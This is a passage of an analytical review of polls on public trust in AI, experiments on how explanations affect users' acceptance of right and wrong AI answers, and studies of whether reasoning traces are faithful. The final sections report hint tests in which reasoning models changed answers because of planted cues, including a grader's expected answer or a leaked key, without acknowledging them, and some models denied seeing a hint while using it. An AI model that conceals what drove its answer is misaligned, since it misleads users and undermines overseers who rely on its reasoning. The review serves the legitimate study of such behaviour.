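- Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which both compare this year's answers with last year's.

| Pollster | Question, shortened | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | How much of the time can you trust information from AI? | 21% most or almost all of the time |
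| NORC | How much do you trust information from AI? | 50% some or a lot |
| Morning Consult | How much do you trust AI? | 63% only a little or not at all |
| Pew Research Center | Does more AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned |
| Gallup | Do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly? | 27% some or a lot |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Are you confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly? | About 60% not confident |
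| Gottfried and colleagues | Are you confident that the US government will regulate AI effectively? | 67% little or no confidence |

The first two questions are about the same thing, but Quinnipiac reports 21 per cent trust and NORC reports 50, mostly because they classify the middle answer differently. Quinnipiac counts the 49 per cent who chose "only some of the time" as having low trust, while NORC counts the 45 per cent who chose "some trust" as trusting. Someone who trusts a chatbot with recipes but not with dosages should answer "only some of the time" to Quinnipiac's question, even if they don't distrust chatbots in general.

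People's opinion of AI's answers can also improve while their opinion of AI gets worse. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre that NORC runs with the Associated Press, surveyed 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August 2026. Confidence in AI-generated information had improved somewhat since 2024, which suggests that trust is not simply flat, although 49 per cent of respondents still had little or none. Yet 52 per cent expected AI to do society more harm than good over the next decade, while 14 per cent expected more good than harm.

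Gallup found a similar split. Americans have become less likely since 2023 to believe that AI gives worse medical advice than people do, but the share who believe that AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent in the past year. People can hold both views, because a more capable machine may be a greater threat to their jobs. For the same reason, Pew's well-known question about concern is a poor measure of trust. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in 2021. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that it had reached 50 per cent by June 2025. A year later it was 52 per cent.

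Answers to questions about government depend heavily on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, as a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, the share of Republicans without confidence in the government's regulation of AI fell from 70 to 61 per cent, while among Democrats it rose by 20 percentage points to 74 per cent. Both groups were probably judging the administration more than anything about AI.

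People may not have the same thing in mind when a pollster says "AI". When Gottfried and colleagues asked which technology came to mind first, about three in ten people mentioned chatbots and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction.

### Why use can rise without trust

The gap between use and trust comes partly from how Quinnipiac asked about use. It asked whether people *had used* AI for research, so someone who tried it once and never went back still counts as a user. The share of users can therefore hardly fall, even if trust does.

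A YouGov poll for the Economist in February 2026 found that 63 per cent of Americans had used AI, but only 23 per cent used it regularly (YouGov, 2026). AP-NORC found that daily use of chatbots rose from 6 per cent in 2024 to 11 per cent in 2026.

The gap is also too large for wording alone to explain. Among American adults, 51 per cent have used AI for research and 21 per cent say they can trust it most of the time. Even if everyone in the second group has used it for research, at least 30 per cent of adults have done so without saying they can trust it most of the time.

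NORC found that people who use AI more often also trust it more. Among daily users, 80 per cent said they trust AI some or a lot, compared with 73 per cent of weekly users, 56 per cent of occasional users and 20 per cent of people who never use it. NORC infers that familiarity appears to build confidence. But if new users came to trust AI as much as existing users do, the growth in use that NORC recorded between April and November 2025 would have raised overall trust by seven or eight percentage points. Quinnipiac found no rise over a slightly longer period, though it asked a different question. Perhaps the people who already trusted AI took it up first, and later users have kept their doubts. NORC asked about trust only once, so its figures can't show whether this happened.

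One reason people use a source they doubt is that its mistakes often do little harm. The uses that grew most in Quinnipiac's polls were research out of curiosity, data analysis and making images, and a wrong answer about the history of the bicycle does no harm. But 20 per cent of Americans have asked AI for medical advice, and Gottfried and colleagues found the same share. Low stakes do not explain why people like the woman with the painkiller ask AI for such advice.

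Pressure at work may explain some of the growth. NORC found that daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 per cent between April and November 2025. But personal use grew as well, and Quinnipiac's figure for school and work projects rose by only three points, which could be chance. Many more people now look things up out of curiosity, which employers' demands can't explain.

Habit is a weaker explanation, since only about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily. Many people now encounter AI without choosing it, because search engines put AI summaries above their results. Six in ten Americans read these summaries, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Trust in other sources has also fallen, and people who doubt every source may use whichever is quickest. AP-NORC found that the share of people with high trust in the federal government's health care information fell from 26 to 16 per cent in two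 years.

People may check what AI tells them before they act on it, which would be the most comforting explanation, but none of these pollsters reports how often they do. The nearest evidence is a hypothetical question from Quinnipiac. Asked to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans, 81 per cent of respondents still wanted both an AI and a human to read theirs, and only 3 per cent wanted the AI alone. This shows that people like the idea of a check, at least when a professional does it.

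Checking for oneself is harder. Only 37 per cent of AP-NORC's respondents said it was easy to know whether information is true. People may also overestimate their ability. In the Quinnipiac poll, 76 per cent of the youngest generation were confident that they could tell a real video from an AI-generated one, yet 38 per cent had shared a video they later found out was AI-generated. In the oldest generation, 21 per cent were confident and 12 per cent had shared one. Young people probably share more videos, which would explain some of the difference in sharing. Both sharing figures leave out people who never found out that a video they shared was AI-generated.

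### Differences between countries

Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, collects the main international surveys. The largest is an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. Overall, 58 per cent of employees used AI at work at least semi-regularly, and 53 per cent trusted it for work. In India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, more than 80 per cent used it regularly and trust was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half used it and between 40 and 48 per cent trusted it.

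The Melbourne researchers asked whether people rely on AI's output when making decisions and are comfortable giving it the information it needs. These questions come closer to measuring a willingness to be vulnerable than anything in the American polls. But people can't rely on a tool they don't use, so some of the correlation between trust and use across countries results from how the question is worded.

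Between 21 March and 4 April 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The share who did was 81 per cent in Singapore, 65 per cent in India, 39 per cent in Great Britain and 31 per cent in the United States, the lowest of the 30 countries. Pew asked Americans that spring whether they trusted their government to regulate AI *effectively*, and 44 per cent did. A ranking that combined results from the two polls would therefore mean little.

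The differences have several competing explanations. Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, describes the latest Trust Barometer from Edelman, a public relations firm. Trust in technology companies fell by three percentage points worldwide but rose in China, where it was about 30 points higher than in the United States. Jones attributes China's result to tight control of information and a restricted press. This may well be part of the reason, and some Chinese respondents may also be guarded with pollsters. Control of information and the press is less convincing as a general explanation, because 67 per cent of people in Mexico and Chile told Ipsos they trusted their governments to regulate AI.

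Another possibility is that the respondents are unrepresentative. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to miss rural and less educated people, and the Melbourne survey's Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and highly educated. The differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education, but that adjustment can't make up for the absence of people without internet access. Stanford HAI also notes that AI use across whole populations is higher in richer countries, the opposite of the workplace pattern. This suggests that surveys of employees in India or Nigeria are a poor guide to those countries as a whole.

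People in some countries may also be more inclined to agree with any statement a pollster reads out, but that would not fully explain the results. It would lead them to agree that AI makes them nervous as readily as that it excites them. In China and Indonesia, which had the highest levels of excitement in the Ipsos survey, fewer than half said they were nervous.

Expected benefits seem a better explanation. In China, 78 per cent of people thought AI would save them time, compared with 56 per cent worldwide. Only 33 per cent of Americans thought it would improve their jobs, compared with 40 per cent worldwide. *AI has failed to win people's trust* (Lahiri, 2026) similarly links American opposition to new data centres with the lack of any clear personal benefit. However, people who trust AI for other reasons will also expect more from it, so these figures don't show whether the trust or the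 expectations came first.

Low trust may also be a reasonable response to how companies and governments behave. Computing's *The age of mistrust, and why it's AI's biggest problem* makes this case for Britain, where 84 per cent of people fear that the government will put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when it regulates AI. The article accuses the largest developers of stealing data to build their models. If this is why people distrust AI, their distrust is aimed at the companies, and it may be justified even if the models are accurate.

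### Whether the trust is deserved

Polls cannot show whether people's trust or distrust of AI is deserved, because that depends on how well the systems work. The 76 per cent of Americans who say they can trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever may be too suspicious or may have judged their tools correctly, depending on which tools they use and what they ask them.

Comparing countries doesn't help much in judging whether people trust chatbots too much or too little. Indians and Americans use many of the same chatbots, but they may ask about different things in different languages. A chatbot can be better at some of these than others, so the two countries' levels of trust could differ and both be justified.

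Changes in trust over time also don't show whether trust is warranted. Developers released new models throughout the year between Quinnipiac's two polls, and trust hardly changed. But comparing the polls falls short of Jacovi and Miller's test, because they did not follow the same people using the same system. A pollster could come closer by asking people how often they think a particular chatbot is right about, say, drug interactions, if someone else then tested the chatbot on such questions.

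## How explanations change what users accept

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme to build AI systems that could explain their decisions. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) quotes the programme's aim of helping people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI. The programme helped make explainable AI (XAI) a research field of its own.

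An explanation can be anything a system offers its user as a reason for an output or an account of how it was produced. Several experiments have found that people who see explanations accept more of a system's right answers and also more of its wrong ones. DARPA had hoped that explanations would lead people to accept more right answers but fewer wrong ones.

### What an explanation shows

When a bank's AI refuses a man a loan, a *feature attribution* shows him how much each fact about him counted. His income might have counted heavily against him and his age slightly in his favour. For text and pictures, attributions are usually highlighted words or coloured maps, like those in the experiments on hotel reviews and skin cancer. An *example-based explanation* shows him past applicants whom the system treats as similar to him, and what happened to their loans. A *counterfactual* describes a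 change that would have reversed the decision. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) gives the example of an applicant who would have got the loan if he had earned $5,000 more.

Language models can also explain their answers in prose. The user may see the reasoning trace the model wrote before answering, or a justification that a model wrote afterwards.

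The counterfactual is probably the most useful of these to the applicant, because he can act on it. But none of them shows that the bank was right to refuse him. An experienced loan officer might learn something from an attribution, since she would be suspicious of a system that gave most weight to the applicant's postcode, but the applicant may not know which facts should count.

Some explanations would not help the loan officer either. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) recount an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an explanation method gave almost the same explanation for labelling a photograph of a dog "flute" as for labelling it "husky". An explanation that looks the same for a right answer and an absurd one cannot help anyone tell them apart. Afroogh and colleagues also describe a radiologist who must decide whether to biopsy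 a lesion she has found on a mammogram. The attribution map only highlights the lesion, which does not help her decide.

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI whether or not it was right, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the Bansal team's law-school test data suggests that the extra agreement did little harm. The 2021 study, which predates ChatGPT, shows that explanations can persuade people without informing them, but leaves open whether some explanations do better.

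### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, account for when explanations help by comparing the effort of checking an AI's answer with the benefit of being right, an approach they borrow from behavioural economics. In their account, following the AI without checking takes no effort at the time. A user will bother with an explanation only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task herself, and if being right is worth the effort.

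Their experiments support this. When the researchers made the task harder, people who were given explanations used them, and followed wrong advice less often than people who saw only the AI's predictions. When the researchers made the explanations harder to understand, people used them less and followed wrong advice more often. Paying people a bonus for doing the task properly also reduced overreliance. In further studies, where people could trade money for less mental effort, they gave up some of their earnings to get an AI's help with a harder task or to get an AI whose explanations were easier to understand. Vasconcelos et al. conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice.

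If they are right, earlier experiments may have found no benefit because using the explanations took as much work as doing the task. Few people will study a chart of 20 weighted factors to check a judgement they could make in five seconds.

Another account, from Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability*, is that an explanation helps only if it lets the user verify the answer. Most explanations don't, which Fok and Weld think is why people and AI together so rarely do better than either alone.

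A simple arithmetic example satisfies both accounts. Suppose an AI claims that 8,633 is not a prime number. A person checking this by trying each prime in turn would need 24 divisions. If the AI explains that 8,633 is 89 × 97, the person can check the claim with one multiplication. An attribution showing that the AI gave the most weight to the last digit would not help the person check it.

An explanation can pass the test in one account and fail the test in the other. The woman with the painkiller might read that it is safe with her tablets because the two drugs "act on different pathways". She can read this in three seconds and may feel that she has checked the answer, but she cannot tell whether the explanation is true or whether it matters. A 300-page mathematical proof has the opposite problem, because a reader could verify every step but hardly anyone will. An explanation has to be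 both quick to use and capable of exposing a wrong answer. Many questions people ask chatbots have no explanation as easy to check as 89 × 97.

### Exam problems with five kinds of explanation

Palod and colleagues studied people who could not easily check the answers. They recruited 125 high-school graduates online and randomly divided them into five groups of 25. Each participant saw eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's most selective engineering colleges, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes a reasoning trace. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem.

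The researchers chose the problems so that four of each participant's eight answers were wrong. Participants had to judge whether each answer was correct. They received $3 for taking part and another 25 cents for every correct judgement, so they had a little to lose by trusting a wrong answer. The groups saw different things alongside the problem:

- the answer alone
- the answer and R1's full reasoning trace
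- the answer and a summary of the trace, which resembles what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was right
- the answer and a two-sided explanation, in which that model argued both for and against it

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
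|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' tables differ slightly from one another. Elsewhere they report the precision of each group's judgements, meaning the share of accepted answers that were right, along with slightly different shares of right answers accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong, these figures also yield the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

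wrong answers accepted = right answers accepted × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For the group that saw only the answer, this is 60.9 × 0.467 ÷ 0.533, or about 53 per cent. It is about 52 per cent with a summary, 55 with a full trace, 58 with a one-sided explanation and 47 with a two-sided one. The discrepancies are small, but they affect the comparison between traces and the answer alone. In one set of figures, people who read traces accepted slightly more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, and in the other they accepted about the same number.

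Full traces improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, contrary to the abstract's claim that only two-sided explanations really did so. Compared with the bare answer, traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and hardly affected acceptance of wrong ones. People who read traces judged as many answers correctly as those who read two-sided explanations, and the test comparing the two groups found no sign of a difference (p = 0.93). The signal-detection measure of this ability, d′, is about 0.57 for traces and 0.54 for two-sided explanations, against 0.16 for the answer alone.

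Both two-sided explanations and summaries led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, though the summaries had a smaller effect. Palod and colleagues nevertheless defend their claim by arguing that only two-sided explanations did both. They also praise the two-sided group for accepting 57.3 per cent of all answers, close to the 50 per cent that were right, but the group that saw only the answer accepted the same share.

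In the introduction, Palod and colleagues go further and claim that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust" compared with the bare answer. But they define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and by this definition it was highest with the bare answer. They also did not test that comparison, since all their significance tests compare another group with the two-sided one.

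Two of those tests favour two-sided explanations. People who read them judged more answers correctly than people who saw the answer alone (p = 0.032), and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). With 25 people per group and 15 comparisons in all, these results are at best suggestive. A simpler comparison of accuracy with and without two-sided explanations gives a difference of 7.3 points, with a margin of error from −2.6 to 17. People who read two-sided explanations also rejected more wrong answers than people who saw the answer alone, but that difference could also be chance (p = 0.16).

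The difference between one-sided and two-sided explanations is the easier one to believe, because of how the researchers produced them. They instructed a model to explain why each answer was correct, including the wrong ones, so readers could not treat its willingness to argue for an answer as evidence that the answer was right.

Two-sided explanations have a similar weakness, because the model has to object to correct answers too. Palod and colleagues give an example in which R1 solved a calculus problem correctly. The case against its answer lists mistakes that someone could make on such a problem, such as getting a sign wrong, but identifies none that R1 made. Objections like these might do little harm when half the answers are wrong. But if a system were right 95 per cent of the time, routine objections to every answer could lead people to reject a lot of sound advice, or they might learn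 to skip the objections.

Whether traces or two-sided explanations are better depends on the system and the stakes. Traces made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, but the system was right 90 per cent of the time, those who read traces would judge about 72 per cent of its answers correctly, and those who read two-sided explanations about 66 per cent. Where a wrong answer can injure someone, two-sided explanations may still be better, because people who read them accepted fewer wrong answers.

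### What people find helpful

After judging each answer, participants also reported whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached it. They said one-sided explanations helped 83 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for two-sided explanations, 64 per cent for summaries and 57 per cent for full traces. One-sided explanations could not have given them this understanding, because the model that wrote them had been given only the problem and R1's answer, not R1's reasoning. Participants also accepted the most wrong answers when shown one-sided explanations, so a company that chose explanations by asking users which they liked would have chosen the type associated with the most such mistakes.

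People react strongly to a trace that seems to make sense. Participants accepted 87 per cent of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent when they didn't. The quality of the answers differed much less. About 45 per cent of answers with traces they found helpful were wrong, compared with about 56 per cent of the others (calculated from the reported figures). An unconvincing trace was therefore weak evidence that the answer was wrong, but participants treated it as strong evidence. Some may also have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

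The faint warning may explain why people did somewhat better with traces than with summaries. A raw trace can contain backtracking, hesitation and confusion, which a 250-word summary may leave out. Palod and colleagues did not test this difference, and it is small enough to be due to chance. But if it is real, companies that replace traces with summaries are removing a clue their users could have used.

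The effect of explanations also depended on what participants already knew. Those who said they immediately knew the answer to a problem judged 80 per cent of the AI's answers correctly with no explanation, but only 64 per cent with a trace and 62 per cent with a two-sided explanation. Those who said they could not solve the problem did better with an explanation. They scored slightly below chance with the answer alone (47 per cent), 59 per cent with a trace and 57 per cent with a two-sided explanation. These subgroups are small, but the pattern makes sense if people who can verify an answer themselves gain nothing from an explanation and may be distracted by it.

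### Flaws that readers miss

The exam problems had right answers, but many questions people ask chatbots have no right answer, or no obvious one. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how people read an AI's reasoning about moral questions. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a situation, the AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its reasoning.

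Some participants read sound reasoning. Others read reasoning into which the researchers had introduced one kind of flaw: the omission of an important step or fact, a contradiction, or a hallucination, meaning a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

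| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and inventions but missed most omissions. The 39 per cent figure for omissions overstates how often people would notice them in ordinary use, because 15.5 per cent of readers reported an error when there was none and the question prompted people to look for one. The woman with the painkiller gets no such prompt. If her chatbot's explanation never mentions her blood-pressure tablets, every sentence in it may be true, and nothing in the text would alert her to the omission. Park and colleagues also examined the unaltered reasoning of six models and found that omissions were the most common kind of error.

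Park and colleagues conclude that users often base their trust on whether they agree with the verdict, even when the reasoning is flawed. This is too pessimistic, because both trust and agreement fell when the reasoning contained made-up information, trust by a full point on a seven-point scale. Park and colleagues infer that agreement goes with less scrutiny because people who agreed more also trusted more (a correlation of 0.82) and people who reported errors trusted less (−0.45). But careful readers who find an error should agree less and trust less, which would produce the same negative correlation.

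Their finding about tone is more troubling. The researchers rewrote the reasoning in a hedged, neutral or confident style, changing only a few words, such as "possibly" or "definitely". The odds that a reader reported an error were nearly 40 per cent lower with the confident wording than with the neutral wording, yet agreement and stated trust stayed the same. A company that tested the confident style only with a trust questionnaire would have missed this effect. The reported effect covers sound and flawed reasoning together, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report an error rather than worse at seeing one, though either would let more errors through.

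In a 2025 study of language models' answers to general-knowledge questions, Sunnie Kim and colleagues looked for features of an answer that would reduce people's reliance on wrong answers. As Palod and colleagues summarise it, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. Fok and Weld's account would predict the result for sources, because a source gives readers a way to check the answer. The result for inconsistencies fits what Park and colleagues found about contradictions, which are among the few flaws readers can see without knowing the subject. Developers can choose whether to hide the contradictions that already occur in a model's answers.

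### Explanations and stated trust

Most research on explanations has addressed the simpler question of whether people trust a system more when it explains itself. They do, slightly. Atf and Lewis combined the results of 90 studies, published between 2017 and 2024 and concerned mainly with older kinds of AI, and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4 per cent of the differences in trust. Atf and Lewis call this correlation "moderate" in their abstract, but it is weak by their own thresholds.

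The studies' results also vary widely around the average, and about 78 per cent of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Given the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anything from about zero to nearly 0.4. In one project they describe, researchers asked residents of a district in Vienna to help create a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculation hardly affected people's trust, which came mostly from knowing that researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had built the tool.

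Two-thirds of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the rest used interviews and observation, so the correlation doesn't show whether people followed good advice more often or whether the systems deserved the trust. Atf and Lewis are aware of this problem. They borrow a distinction between "trust enforcement", which presents selected facts to make people trust, and "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide. A one-sided explanation is a clear case of trust enforcement.

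Sunny's experiment shows how easily high trust can be mistaken for success. Fifteen people played a loan-approval game with two AI systems, one about 90 per cent accurate and the other about 65 per cent. Average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 without explanations to 4.22 with interactive ones, which let people question the system. These figures are very uncertain because only about four people received each type of explanation. Sunny also reports that participants accepted the worse system more readily when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning, and takes this as a sign that people value a transparent process. If a larger study confirmed this finding, it would better support the conclusion that explanations produce unwarranted trust.

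### The case against explainable AI

Afroogh and some fifty co-authors from universities and technology companies argue that researchers should stop trying to earn users' trust with explanations. Their claim is narrower than their title suggests. They object to explanations produced after the fact, for a system too complex to understand, to bring users' trust to the right level. They do not object to models simple enough for experts to understand directly, or to developers using explanation tools to find faults.

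As part of their case, they cite two experiments. In one, people treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and did not weigh its content. In the other, meaningless placebo explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. The placebo result is more damaging because it resembles Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust, in that the researchers removed the meaningful content and trust stayed about the same.

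Other evidence in the paper is weaker than it looks. In a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when a biased AI gave them advice with explanations. The explanations failed to alert the clinicians to the bias, but biased advice would lower accuracy even without explanations, so the fall doesn't show that the explanations did harm. Afroogh and colleagues also count reduced trust in a system as evidence against explanations, though they concede that it may be a success if people have learned when not to trust the system.

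They also offer two arguments of principle. The first is that an accurate explanation of a complex model will be too complicated for users, while one that users can understand will leave out or distort what the model did. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to show users how the model works, but an explanation can help people judge an answer without describing the model. If an AI claims that 8,633 is not prime, the factorization 89 × 97 is all a user needs to check the claim, even though it doesn't describe how the AI reached it.

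The second argument concerns methods that explain a complex model with a simpler one. If the simpler model matched the original completely, the original would be understandable and would need no explanation. If it didn't, someone would need a third model to explain the gap between them, then a fourth, and so on. This regress doesn't follow. People can find their way with a street map that leaves out nearly everything about a city, without needing a second map to explain the first. Omissions matter only if they affect what someone is using the map or model for. Afroogh and colleagues make a stronger point when they note that users of an AI explanation seldom know whether its omissions affect their use of it.

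The earlier experiments of Vasconcelos et al. are the best reply to the general claim that explanations cannot bring trust closer to the right level. They show that the claim is false, because making explanations easier to understand reduced overreliance, which should not have happened if explanations could only persuade. But this result applies where an explanation makes a wrong answer easier to catch. It gives little reason to expect the same benefit from a fluent paragraph about drug pathways, and chatbots mostly give explanations of that kind.

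As an alternative, Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts test AI systems and certify how well they perform. They compare this with paracetamol, which doctors used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical trials had shown that it worked. The comparison is useful but limited, because a chatbot's answers vary more than paracetamol tablets do. If the woman with the painkiller knew her chatbot was certified as right about drugs nine times in ten, she could judge roughly how much to rely on it, but not whether tonight's answer is wrong. In Guo and colleagues' terms, certification can reduce reliance loss, but reducing discrimination loss requires evidence about the particular answer.

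Afroogh and colleagues seem to accept this, because they also want systems to make users verify individual recommendations, for instance by asking them why one might be wrong. That question closely resembles the second half of a two-sided explanation, except that users have to supply the objections themselves.

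## Whether explanations are true to the model

An explanation can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, because the reasons it gives may have played no part in producing the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that people easily confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reports how the model reached its output. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a decision has legal consequences.

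Suppose the woman with the painkiller had told her chatbot that her sister takes both drugs without trouble, and it had replied that the combination is safe because the drugs "act on different pathways". If it would have advised caution without the remark about her sister, its explanation omits what decided the answer. The claim about pathways may still be correct, and a pharmacist might approve of it.

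Researchers often treat a model's reasoning trace as if it were faithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

### Why approval is the wrong measure

Two chatbots could print the same paragraph about drug pathways, one after comparing the two drugs and the other after being swayed by the remark about the sister. Readers would have to rate the paragraphs equally because they are identical, but only the first is faithful. Asking more people, or more careful ones, would not help, because they would still be rating only the text, and faithfulness depends on how the text relates to the model. Palod and colleagues' participants, for instance, gave their highest ratings to explanations that were not based on DeepSeek R1's reasoning at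 all.

Many companies also use human approval to train models, reinforcing the responses that people rate highly. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that this may conflict with faithful explanation. A rater will probably prefer the paragraph about pathways to an admission that the sister's experience tipped the answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of whoever gives the explanation, and calls pursuing it in AI an ethical issue.

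### The hint test

Researchers can't usually observe what caused an answer, but they can plant a cause and see whether the explanation reports it. The basic test has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B".
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to B, since the hint probably caused the change.
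4. Check whether the explanation in those cases acknowledges the hint.

faithfulness rate = explanations that acknowledge the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed

If a hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and 12 of the explanations acknowledge it, the rate is 40 per cent.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues used this approach on models that reasoned step by step. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they gave the models sample questions whose answers followed a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention why.

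The models of that period generally wrote out their reasoning only when a prompt told them to. Developers have since trained reasoning models to do so before every answer, and in 2025 Anthropic tested whether two of them acknowledged using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The unfaithful reasoning traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a long trace is not a sign of faithfulness. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that denied seeing a hint while using it.

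Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, several released in late 2025 or early 2026. He used 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a written hint had changed the answer. A Claude model used as a judge classified the trace as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and had little to do with their size.

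The large apparent improvement on 2025 is probably not real. Young also tested DeepSeek R1 and got 74.8 per cent, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge was more lenient.

The choice of judge matters a great deal. Young's second method searched each trace for telltale words, such as "professor", and counted any match as an acknowledgement. It then passed the remaining traces to a panel of three other models.

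| What the hint said | Changed answers | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

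The professor's hint ranks second from bottom by one method and top by the other because the methods measure different things. Nearly every trace mentions the professor, but the Claude judge had to decide whether the reasoning *depended* on him. A trace might include his opinion and a stated plan to solve the problem independently, then end with his answer. Whether that counts as faithful depends on how much an explanation has to disclose, which researchers disagree about.

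Some of the changed answers may also have had nothing to do with the hint. In a sixth condition, Young only reordered the options so that the target came first, and 186 answers still changed. If about as many answers changed by chance in the other conditions, the hint had no influence to report in more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the top row. The acknowledgement rate for the rest would then be about 50 per cent rather than 35.5. The correction would be small for the larger groups.

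These results cover only open-weight models. Outsiders can't easily run the test on the leading commercial models because the companies that sell them don't release the full traces.

### Objections and other tests

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace that leaves out the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no explanation can list every influence on an answer and the reasons a trace does give may also have mattered. This is a fair objection to calling such traces fabricated, but the omission still matters to users because the test keeps only cases in which the hint apparently tipped the answer. An explanation that omits the deciding factor will mislead users even if the rest is accurate, and Park and colleagues found that omissions are the flaw readers most often miss.

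Passing the test doesn't establish much either. A trace that mentions the professor may be silent about other influences that nobody planted. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) complains that each such test is tied to one shortcut, and proposes a more general standard. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. If the reasoning is faithful, whatever in the prompt affects the answer should pass through the chain of thought, so that:

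I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

The left side is the information that the prompt still gives about the answer once the chain of thought is known. If it is well above zero, some information from the prompt influenced the answer without appearing in the chain of thought. But a value near zero only means that the chain of thought *could* have determined the answer. A model that settled on B immediately, wrote a page of invented reasons and ended with "so the answer is B" would also have a value near zero.

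To test whether a reasoning trace reflects the computation behind a model's answer, researchers cut the trace short or insert a mistake, then let the model continue. For example, they might change 12 × 15 = 180 to 12 × 15 = 190. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats a trace as weak evidence about the underlying computation if such changes rarely affect the answer. However, the answer may also stay the same because a capable model corrected the mistake.

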